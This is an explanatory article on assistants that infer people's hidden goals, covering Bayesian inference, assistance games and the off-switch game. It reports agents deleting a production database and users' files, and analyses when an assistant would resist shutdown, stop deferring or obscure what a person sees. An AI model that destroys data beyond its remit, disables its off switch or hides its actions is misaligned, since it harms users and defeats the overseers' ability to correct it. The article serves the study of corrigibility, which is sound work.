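# Assistants that infer what people want: how they act on hidden human states, and what happens when the model of the person is wrong

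## How an assistant acts on a guess about what someone wants

An assistive AI does tasks for a person, such as tidying files, booking meetings, writing code or cooking, but it rarely has a full statement of what she wants. One way to build such a system is to have it estimate the missing part from what she says and does, then take the action with the best average result under that estimate. This approach comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that scanned a user's email, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked her, or did nothing.

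Much more now depends on such guesses, because assistants built on language models can run commands and spend money between a user's checks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented incidents in which AI agents failed the people who used or encountered them. In one, from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. People disagree about how far an assistant should rely on inferences about its users and others, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when its model of the person is wrong.

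### Why an assistant has to guess

The most obvious reason an assistant has to guess is that people leave things out of their requests. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested an assistant on simulated users who might ask for an omelette without mentioning that they also want non-dairy milk or drinks served first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) represents what the user wants as a set of details, each weighted by importance. The request states some of them, and the assistant's score is the weighted share of the whole set that ends up in its final specification.

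Longer instructions would help only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, assume that a person cannot correctly write down her utility function, the rule that scores every outcome by how much she values it. Much of what people care about comes to mind only when somebody gets it wrong. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, similarly requires commercial models to work from an understanding of human intentions and values where instructions do not cover a situation.

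An assistant can infer part of what someone wants from their behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people constantly reveal information about their preferences, often without meaning to. Someone who pushes a robot aside reveals a preference that probably holds beyond that one movement. Shoes lined up by the front door are evidence that somebody in the house cares about tidy shoes.

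### The file in the bin

Suppose a user drags a file to the bin on her computer. She may want it deleted for good, or archived so that it's out of sight but still there if she needs it. The assistant can observe her dragging the file, but it can't directly observe which of these she wants.

A hidden state is a fact about the person that the assistant cannot observe directly. Here it is a goal, but it can also be a belief. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will wrongly conclude that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. The hidden state can also be a bias, such as a habit of putting off work she cares about a great deal.

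Before the drag, the assistant gives deletion and archiving a probability of 0.5 each. These starting probabilities are the prior. The assistant also needs a human model, which assumes how likely each human action is given the hidden state. In this model, a user who wants deletion drags the file to the bin with probability 0.9. A user who wants archiving does so with probability 0.3, and otherwise moves it to a folder. The two numbers need not add up to 1 because they describe users with different goals. The assistant combines the prior with the human model using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action given that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

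$$P(\text{delete}\mid\text{drag})=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.3\times 0.5}=0.75$$

The result, 0.75 for deletion and 0.25 for archiving, is the assistant's belief, meaning its probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

To choose an action, the assistant also needs values for the outcomes. Emptying the bin is worth +4 if the user wanted deletion and −20 if she wanted to keep the file. Leaving the bin alone is worth 0 either way. Asking first subtracts 0.5 for the interruption, and we assume that she answers truthfully and the assistant then does what she wants. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each one is.

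| Action | If she wants deletion | If she wants archiving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the bin | +4 | −20 | 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 20 = −2 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +3.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 × 3.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = +2.5 |

Deletion is three times as likely as archiving, and emptying the bin is still the worst of the three options. The assistant asks.

Repeating the sum for every possible belief gives a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the assistant has observed. With these values the assistant should leave the bin alone when the probability of deletion is below 0.125, empty it when the probability is above 0.975, and ask in between. LookOut worked the same way, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. The thresholds depend on how bad each outcome would be. An unwanted calendar window is worse for a user deep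 in other work, so, as Horvitz noted, the system should then act only at a higher probability. Users could also set LookOut's two thresholds themselves.

Asking a question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. In the file example, knowing the answer would raise the expected value of the assistant's best option from 0 to 3, which is more than the 0.5 penalty for asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a language-model assistant, REVOIR, around this comparison. Nobody can list every intention a sentence might express, so a language model proposes a handful of candidates and scores how well each fits the conversation, as an approximation to Bayes' rule. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks only when the expected improvement over acting at once exceeds the penalty for asking.

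On the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of hidden preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and the users in these tests were simulated. Real people give vaguer answers, so it is unclear how much of REVOIR's advantage would remain with them.

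In another experiment, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less and relied more on corrections when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. The file example shows why that can be sensible. If the user could restore a deleted file at a loss of 1, emptying the bin would be worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.75. That is more than asking is worth, even though the assistant's belief about what she wants is the same.

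Mistakes in real file systems are often harder to undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including one where an agent deleted files the user had asked it to archive. Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% were unrecoverable. Nothing suggests that these agents used Bayes' rule to infer their users' goals, so the reports are evidence about the size of the loss, not the quality of the inference. Asking for approval has a drawback too. Zhong and colleagues describe users who, worn down by constant prompts, approve everything or turn the prompts off. Wang and colleagues found that what a user can stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between her interventions. That amount is a feature of the deployment, so the −20 in the example depends on the setting as much as on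 the assistant.

### Where the human model comes from

The example assumed 0.9 and 0.3. Researchers usually derive such numbers from a reward function, which gives each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person values it. A hidden variable, the reward parameter θ, determines the person's reward function. In the file example, θ has two possible values, one for deletion and one for archiving. For a robot that crosses a room, Jeon and colleagues use three weights: one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal.

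Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also described a difficulty that remains today, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. A Bayesian assistant instead keeps the candidates and assigns each a probability.

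Either way, IRL needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. Perfect choice is too strict, since a single slip by the person could rule out her true reward function. The usual substitute is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\theta(a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\theta(a')\big)}$$

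Here $Q_\theta(a)$ is the value of action $a$, later consequences included, to a person with reward parameter θ, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The coefficient β sets how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best action. (*The Off-Switch Game* uses the letter the other way round, with 0 for a perfectly rational person.)

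*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists this model among the most common models of behaviour in IRL. According to Jeon and colleagues, it has this shape because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average, which means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that one.

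The formula can produce the numbers in the file example. Suppose the user either drags the file to the bin or moves it to a folder. Dragging it to the bin is better for her by 2.2 if she wants deletion and worse by 0.85 if she wants archiving. These values are on her own scale of convenience, which is separate from the +4 and −20. With β = 1, the formula gives a 0.90 probability that she drags the file to the bin if she wants deletion, and 0.30 if she wants archiving.

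The model is known to overestimate the probability of a choice that comes in several near-identical versions. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a person who can go left or right. Both ways are equally good, so the model predicts left with probability 0.5. If the right-hand way is split into three near-identical paths, the predicted probability of left falls to 0.25, though the person has no new reason to go right.

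### One wrong number

Now suppose the assistant assumes that a user who wants archiving drags the file to the bin with probability 0.02, when the true probability is still 0.3. Everything else stays the same. Its belief in deletion after the drag becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or about 0.978. Emptying the bin now appears to be worth 3.48 and asking 3.41, so the assistant empties the bin.

The assistant correctly derives its belief from the prior and the human model, then chooses the action with the highest expected value under that belief. But one in four users who make this gesture still wants the file kept. The true expected value of emptying the bin is therefore still −2, while asking is worth 2.5. The assistant empties the bin because doing so appears better than asking by 0.07. The wrong number makes asking look pointless because, at a belief of 0.978, an answer seems to be worth about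 0.43, just under the 0.5 deducted for asking.

The harm also doesn't grow smoothly with the error. An assistant that assumed 0.03, a tenfold mistake, would still ask and do no damage here, but below about 0.023 it would stop asking.

This is misspecification, which means that the assistant's assumptions don't match the truth. More data of the same kind may not correct the mismatch. If the user has a separate goal for each file, a thousand more drags won't correct the 0.02, because the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about each goal but treats the 0.02 as fixed. Something outside the calculation, such as complaints about lost files, has to prompt a change to the human model.

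The error can also be hard to notice. An assistant that applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 4.6, when the right value is 1, assumes the user is more careful than she is. The probability of dragging is then almost 1 for a user who wants deletion and about 0.02 for one who wants archiving. The assistant therefore assigns a probability of 0.98 to deletion and again empties the bin.

Researchers have drawn four lessons from this kind of failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see uncertainty as a safeguard, because an assistant that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to leave decisions to her, including whether to switch it off, as long as she chooses reasonably well. Others want correction and shutdown to work regardless of what the assistant has inferred, so that a bad model of the person cannot prevent them. A third group still relies mainly on inference but looks for human models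 whose errors lead to caution rather than to confident mistakes. The most sceptical would have the assistant help without inferring goals at all, for instance by widening the range of things the person can do.

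## The assistance game and what it assumes each side can observe

The file example ended after one decision, but an assistant that works with someone for an afternoon makes hundreds, and each one changes the situation and gives the person something new to react to. Researchers usually describe problems of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probability of reaching the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

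*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduced the hidden-goal MDP, a Markov decision process in which the assistant can't see the person's goal. At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach, and keeps it until the episode ends. She and the assistant then take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, and it can always pass on its turn. All the rewards are hers, and the assistant tries to maximize their expected total.

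The person enters the model as a fixed policy, π(a | s, g), which is the probability that she takes action a in state s when her goal is g. She may be good or bad at reaching her goals. After each of her actions the assistant updates its belief:

$$P(g\mid O_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(g\mid O_{t-1})\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

This is Bayes' rule, as in the file example, applied after every action. $O_t$ is everything the assistant has observed so far, and Z is the rescaling factor. Fern and colleagues built assistants this way for two game-like tasks and for finding folders on a desktop computer. The assistants substantially reduced users' effort in all three.

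In this model the person never does anything for the assistant's benefit. If the assistant is confused, she carries on as before.

### Making the person a player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the person a reason to help the assistant learn what she wants. They raised two objections to using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for assistance. First, a robot that watches someone every morning could learn that coffee is desirable and seek it for itself, when it should get coffee for her. Second, IRL assumes that people do a task efficiently, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot how. She would teach it better by explaining the steps and pointing out where the spare supplies are.

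Their answer was a game with two players and one reward function, now usually known as an assistance game. Formally it is a tuple:

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A^{H},\mathcal A^{R}\},\ T,\ \{\Theta,R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma\rangle$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of world states. $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant, and $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ is the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward for one step if the person's parameter is θ. Both sides know the prior $P_0$, which covers the starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In the file example, the world state is where the file is, Θ has two members, $P_0$ gives each probability 0.5, and R contains the +4 and the −20.

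Chance selects a starting state and a θ, which then stays the same throughout. The person sees θ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both see the current state and both act, and they receive the same reward. In the original game they act at the same moment. In the version that Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use, she goes first and the assistant sees her move before choosing its own, as happened with the file. The objective is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total:

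$$\max_{\pi^H,\ \pi^R}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The average is taken over every random quantity, including θ. A solution is therefore a pair of policies that does well on average across the people the prior allows for, weighted by how likely each one is, so it may work badly for an unusual person.

Teaching and learning arise because the person and the assistant share a reward, even though the objective has no explicit term for either. The shared reward can also give an unsure assistant a reason to let the person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

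Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that took this at face value would make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the assistant then makes 50 of each and the total is 51. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she considered only her own turn, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

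This "best pair" is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before she learned θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half. A later thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), uses two less demanding standards. A best response is the assistant's best policy given a particular human policy. In a pedagogic equilibrium, each side's policy is a best response to the other's. The two can still settle into an equilibrium that is worse than another one, because neither can improve the outcome by changing alone.

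### Who sees what

Later versions of the game change what each side can observe. Hadfield-Menell describes one in which the person only gives orders. Her orders give the assistant evidence about θ but don't change the world, and the assistant decides whether to carry them out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which neither side has to see the whole state of the world, and each gets its own observations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers a repeated game in which θ can change every round, so the user may want one file deleted and the next one archived.

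| | Original game | Orders only | Partially observable | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Both see it | Both see it | Each side has its own observations, which may be incomplete | No world state apart from θ |
| θ | Person only | Person only | Person only | Person only, each round |
| Person's actions | Both see them | Both see them, as orders | Assistant sees them only if its observations reveal them | Both see them |
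| Assistant's actions | Both see them | Her orders depend only on the world state and θ | Person sees them only if her observations reveal them | Both see them |
| Reward received | Person can work it out; not an input to the assistant's policy | Not an input to the assistant's policy | Not an input to either policy | Both see it |
| Other side's policy | Known, if they play the best pair | Assistant has a model of hers | Known, if they play the best pair | Not given; each side learns separately |

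It matters whether the assistant sees the reward. If it emptied the bin and then saw a reward of −20, it would know at once that the person had wanted the file. In the original game, both sides receive the reward, but the assistant's policy takes only states and actions as inputs. That is closer to real life, where an assistant sees no numerical reward when someone loses a file.

In the repeated game, the assistant sees the reward for what it and the person just did, but it can't work out what a different response would have earned, because that depends on θ. It also has no prior over θ, so it can't average over the possible values. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead compare the total reward over all the rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, and they design algorithms to keep the shortfall small. The sequence of θs can follow any pattern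 but must be fixed before play begins, so the model doesn't cover someone whose wishes change because of what the assistant did earlier.

Researchers often simplify by assuming that the person and the assistant can both see the whole world. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a helper for household tasks, makes this assumption and notes that earlier work on assistance with unknown goals did too. Without it, the person can lose track of what the assistant has done. Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant with exactly her goals may then have reasons to obscure what she sees.

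The last row is the least realistic. People don't publish their policies, and Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, doubt that people are as skilled at game theory as the equilibria require. People face the same difficulty with the assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can form well-calibrated beliefs about a world she only partly sees if she knows the assistant's policy, or at least has a well-calibrated prior over it, but few users of a commercial assistant meet either condition.

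Researchers usually get around this by choosing a human model, holding it fixed and looking for the assistant's best response to it. This returns to the approach of Fern and colleagues, though the human model may now include teaching or talking.

### Why the assistant's belief becomes part of the state

With the human model fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s and infers θ from the person's actions.

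One clue is rarely enough, so a good policy has to take account of the whole history. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and no assistant could store a separate instruction for each. The assistant can use its belief instead, because a classic result about POMDPs is that the belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well. If two histories lead to the same world state and the same belief about θ, the assistant should do the same thing next.

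It can therefore treat the pair (s, b), where b is its belief, as the state of an ordinary MDP. The value of being in that state is

$$V(s,b)=\max_{a}\Big\{\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s',b')\big]\Big\}$$

where R now also averages over what the person may do. The sum is the average reward for this step. The last term is the value of what follows, and it depends on b′, the belief the assistant will hold after seeing her next action. A question loses 0.5 in the sum and can earn it back only through b′.

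To update its belief from b to b′, the assistant needs to know her whole policy, not just the action she took, as Lazarski and Fisac stress, because Bayes' rule compares how probable that action was under each θ. For example, making one paperclip and one staple means that θ is exactly 0.5 if she was thinking only of her own turn, but somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55 if she was teaching.

To find both policies at once, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both sides see, tells the assistant what to do and gives the person a rule listing her action for every possible θ. Because θ is the only thing she knows and the assistant doesn't, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. With four actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 4¹⁰ rules to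 choose from at every step, which is more than a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works for people who don't choose perfectly.

Planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) starts from a fixed human policy and trains the assistant to predict θ and the person's actions. The assistant can then search ahead using these predictions in place of the facts it can't observe.

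### What "maximise expected value" leaves open

In the file example the assistant gave deletion a probability of 0.75 and asked. With the same evidence and values, two other decision rules would each have led to a different action. An assistant that plans for the single likeliest θ treats deletion as certain. It values emptying the bin at 4 and asking at 3.5, so it empties the bin, even though the expected value of doing so is −2. Fern and colleagues also allow for an assistant that maximises the worst-case total. The worst outcome is −20 for emptying the bin, −0.5 for asking and 0 for leaving it alone, so that assistant leaves it alone, and would do so at any probability of deletion below 1.

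Planning for the most likely θ takes less computation because the assistant solves one ordinary MDP instead of weighing many. This approach does no harm when all mistakes are about equally bad, but here one mistake loses a file and the other leaves some clutter.

There is a respectable shortcut for some problems, which is to plan for the mean of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is optimal in what they call the deployment phase, when the assistant acts alone and gets no further evidence. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the prior is uniform. After seeing two staples, the assistant believes θ is somewhere between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It can then act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples. The shortcut works because the reward is linear in θ. For p paperclips and q staples,

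$$\mathbb E[\theta p+(1-\theta)q]=\mathbb E[\theta]\,p+(1-\mathbb E[\theta])\,q$$

so the average reward and the reward at the average θ are the same number.

This fails when the reward isn't linear in θ. Suppose θ is the hour at which someone wants a meeting, either 9 a.m. or 3 p.m. with equal probability. A meeting at the right hour is worth 1 to her, and a meeting at any other hour is worth 0. The mean of θ is noon. The assistant has to average the rewards instead of the hours, which gives 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. an expected reward of 0.5 each and noon an expected reward of 0.

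It can also fail when there is more to learn. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mean is 0.5 and the assistant's best choice without asking is to make 50 of each, worth 50. An answer from the person would let it make 90 of the right thing, so asking is worth up to 40. If θ is certain to be 0.5, the mean is the same but asking is worth nothing.

Another common approximation, called QMDP, keeps the whole belief but assumes that all doubt will be gone after the next step. For each θ, the assistant works out how good each action would be if it knew θ from then on, and picks the action with the best average:

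$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,Q^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)$$

This avoids planning over future beliefs, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues choose their assistant's actions this way, minimising expected cost instead of maximising reward. The drawback is that QMDP assumes the assistant will soon learn what the person wants, even if it doesn't ask. In the file example, if leaving the bin alone lets the assistant act again a moment later, it expects to know by then what she wants, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Asking leads to the same knowledge but loses 0.5, so it is worth only 2.5, and the assistant waits. If she does nothing in the meantime, its belief is still 0.75 and the values are the same, so it keeps waiting and never asks or does anything else.

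How much this matters depends on how quickly people's ordinary actions reveal their goals. Fern and colleagues expected this to happen quickly in many cases, so an assistant could watch, update its belief about the goal and choose actions without planning ahead, and still do nearly as well. They didn't test assistants that could ask questions, but thought those would need to plan only a little way ahead.

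Lazarski and Fisac describe the QMDP assumption as optimistic and rarely exact. They give an example where watching a person isn't enough for a robot to learn what she wants. The two are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts the block at the side. If the robot had assigned a probability of 0.25 to her wanting A, that rises only to 0.4, even if she never makes a mistake, because half the people who want B would have done the same. The robot then finishes shape B.

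The robot's doubt does end in one step if people who want B always put the block on top and the robot expects them to. Lazarski and Fisac prove that QMDP is exact for a class of games in which goals and actions can be matched this way.

### The scale problem

When the assistant averages over θ, it adds up payoffs that belong to different hypothetical people. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the person prefers coffee and 0.4 to the hypothesis that she prefers tea. Under each hypothesis, the drink she prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Coffee has an expected value of 0.6 and tea 0.4, so the assistant chooses coffee. If the payoffs under the tea hypothesis are doubled, tea's expected value rises to 0.8 and the assistant chooses tea. Yet neither hypothetical person's preferences have changed, since someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0 prefers tea just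 as someone who values them at 1 and 0 does.

The file example depends on the scale in the same way. Divide all the values in the archiving column by 20, so that losing the file is −1 and an unnecessary question −0.025. A user who wants archiving still ranks the three actions in the same order. But emptying the bin is now worth 2.75 and asking about 2.62, and the assistant empties it. (Adding a constant to a column is harmless, because it raises every action's expected value by the same amount.)

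Behaviour only partly determines the scale of a person's rewards. If she chose perfectly, her choices would reveal nothing about the scale, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which action is best. If she is Boltzmann-rational, her mistakes reveal something about it. When β = 1 and two options differ in value by 1, she picks the better one with probability 0.73. If both values were doubled, that probability would rise to 0.88. More consistent choices would then suggest that more is at stake for her.

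However, the Boltzmann formula contains β and the values only as a product, so doubling the values and halving β leaves the probability at 0.73. The assistant therefore can't distinguish a careful person with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake, however many choices it observes. To infer the scale of her values from her behaviour, it has to assume a value for β, and that value has to be correct under each hypothesis.

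Even with the right β, the assistant couldn't infer the −20 for the file from her choice between bin and folder, because that choice reflects only convenience. It has to get that value from another source, such as what she says, how people react to losing files, or a designer's judgement.

Designers often set the scale by convention. The helper in *NOPA* receives a reward of 1 for reaching the person's goal, whatever it is, minus a penalty for its actions. In the office-supplies game, the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1. These conventions are convenient, but nothing in the evidence supports them. A helper that receives 1 for any goal would value fetching a snack as much as fetching an inhaler, and would fetch the snack if it assigned that goal a slightly higher probability.

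### Which evidence the assistant may use

An assistant's belief also depends on what it counts as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant, CLIPS, that learns from what a person says and does. CLIPS models her as having made a joint plan, following her part of it and sometimes saying some of the plan aloud. A language model estimates how likely she would be to say those words under each possible plan. If she asks for the red key and there are several, CLIPS favours the one that would help her reach the goal she seems to be pursuing.

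CLIPS was tested on a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and on simulated household tasks, such as laying a table when a person has put out three plates and asks for forks and knives. It was more accurate and more helpful than OpenAI's GPT-4V and than assistants that followed instructions literally or looked only at actions. Its inferences were also close to those of human raters.

A joint plan includes predictions about what the assistant itself will do, so the assistant can mistake its own actions for evidence about what the person wants. Suppose there are two equally likely goals. Under the plan for the first, the assistant should be helping, and it would stand still at any given step with probability 0.1. The second goal needs no help, and under its plan the assistant would stand still with probability 0.9. If the assistant stands still because it is unsure what to do, and then counts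 this as evidence, its belief that the person needs no help rises to 0.9 after one step and about 0.99 after two, even though the person has done nothing to suggest it. As this belief grows, the assistant has less reason to start helping.

Somebody watching the pair from outside could reasonably draw that conclusion, if both really were following her plan. The assistant can't, because it stood still for reasons of its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperative inference had made this mistake. Their correction treats the assistant's actions as interventions, which they write with the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Leaving aside what she says, the belief becomes

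$$P\big(g,\pi\mid s_{1:T},\,a^{H}_{1:T},\,\mathrm{do}(a^{R}_{1:T})\big)\ \propto\ P(g,\pi)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a^{H}_t\mid s_t,\pi)$$

where g is her goal and π the joint plan. Only her actions are weighed. The assistant's own actions still matter through the state $s_t$, because they change the situation she is responding to. If it unlocks a door and she walks through, her walking through is evidence about her goal. The unlocking isn't. Fern and colleagues had followed the same rule ten years earlier, leaving the belief unchanged after each of the assistant's own turns.

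## The view that uncertainty makes an assistant defer

An assistant that treats a person's actions as evidence of what she wants can also learn from her switching it off. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley have built an approach to AI safety on this idea. A robot that is sure its job is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't fetch anything once it is off. But if the robot is unsure what people want, it can treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan may be wrong.

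In a progress report, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) listed among its results that machines solving an assistance game let people switch them off.

On this view, uncertainty about what people want would make assistants corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown and have no incentive to prevent it. They would do this by deferring, which means leaving such decisions to the person.

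### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the result in a game with a single decision. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the person, while switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

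Suppose the assistant believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person always chooses what is better for her.

| Assistant's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to her | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because she stops the action in the 40% of cases where it would lose 10.

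The general result takes one more step. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. That is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0, whatever U turns out to be. It must therefore be at least as good on average:

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb E[U],\,0)$$

Deferring is strictly better whenever the assistant assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. As with asking in the file example, a free and reliable answer can't make the assistant's best choice worse.

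The argument works even for a confident assistant. If it is 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. Nor does the person have to be cleverer than the machine. She may have no idea how to carry out the plan, so long as she can tell whether it is good for her. (This assumes that she can see enough of the situation to judge.)

The robot gains from deferring only because her decision depends on U. If lightning shut the robot down at random, the expected value of waiting out the storm would be an average of 0 and the value of acting, which can't exceed the better of the two. An assistant that models the person as a random interruption therefore has the same reason to bypass her as it would have to fit a lightning rod. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal, but for this reason it exempts agents that have well-founded uncertainty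 about their objective and correctly model people as the source of that objective.

### How good her judgement has to be

People press the wrong button sometimes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)(10)+0.4\,\varepsilon(-10)=6-10\varepsilon$$

Acting is still worth 2, so the assistant stops deferring once ε exceeds 0.4. If she chooses by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1.

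The 0.4 is also the probability that the assistant is wrong if it acts. If it believes with probability p that U is +10, and p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10ε. Deferring is therefore better when her error rate, ε, is less than the assistant's, 1 − p. An assistant that is 95% sure will defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. If the bad outcome is worth −50 instead of −10, the same assistant will defer to someone who is wrong up to about 21% of the time.

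If an assistant is completely certain of U, any chance that she will make a mistake is enough to make deferring the worse choice. If it knows that U is +10, for example, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − ε), which is less for any ε above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that not deferring is sometimes right, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

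The model for adults is the Boltzmann model, in which a person's mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. With U at +10 or −10 and β = 1, the person errs about once in 22,000 decisions. At β = 0.1, she errs 27% of the time, and deferring is still worth 3.3. Acting becomes the better choice only when β falls to about 0.04. This is reassuring if people are most reliable when the stakes are highest, but the toddler isn't, and an adult judging an unfamiliar and dangerous plan may not be either.

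If the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ is how quickly she becomes more willing as the action gets better. C is the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done by itself. The first term is what the assistant gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is, and the second is what her overruling would lose if she did it at random. For a perfectly rational person and a bell curve with the example's mean of 2 and variance of 96, the first term is about 3.8 and the second about 0.8, so deferring is worth about 3 more than acting. If on average she is less willing to allow better actions, the first term is negative and deferring can't be best.

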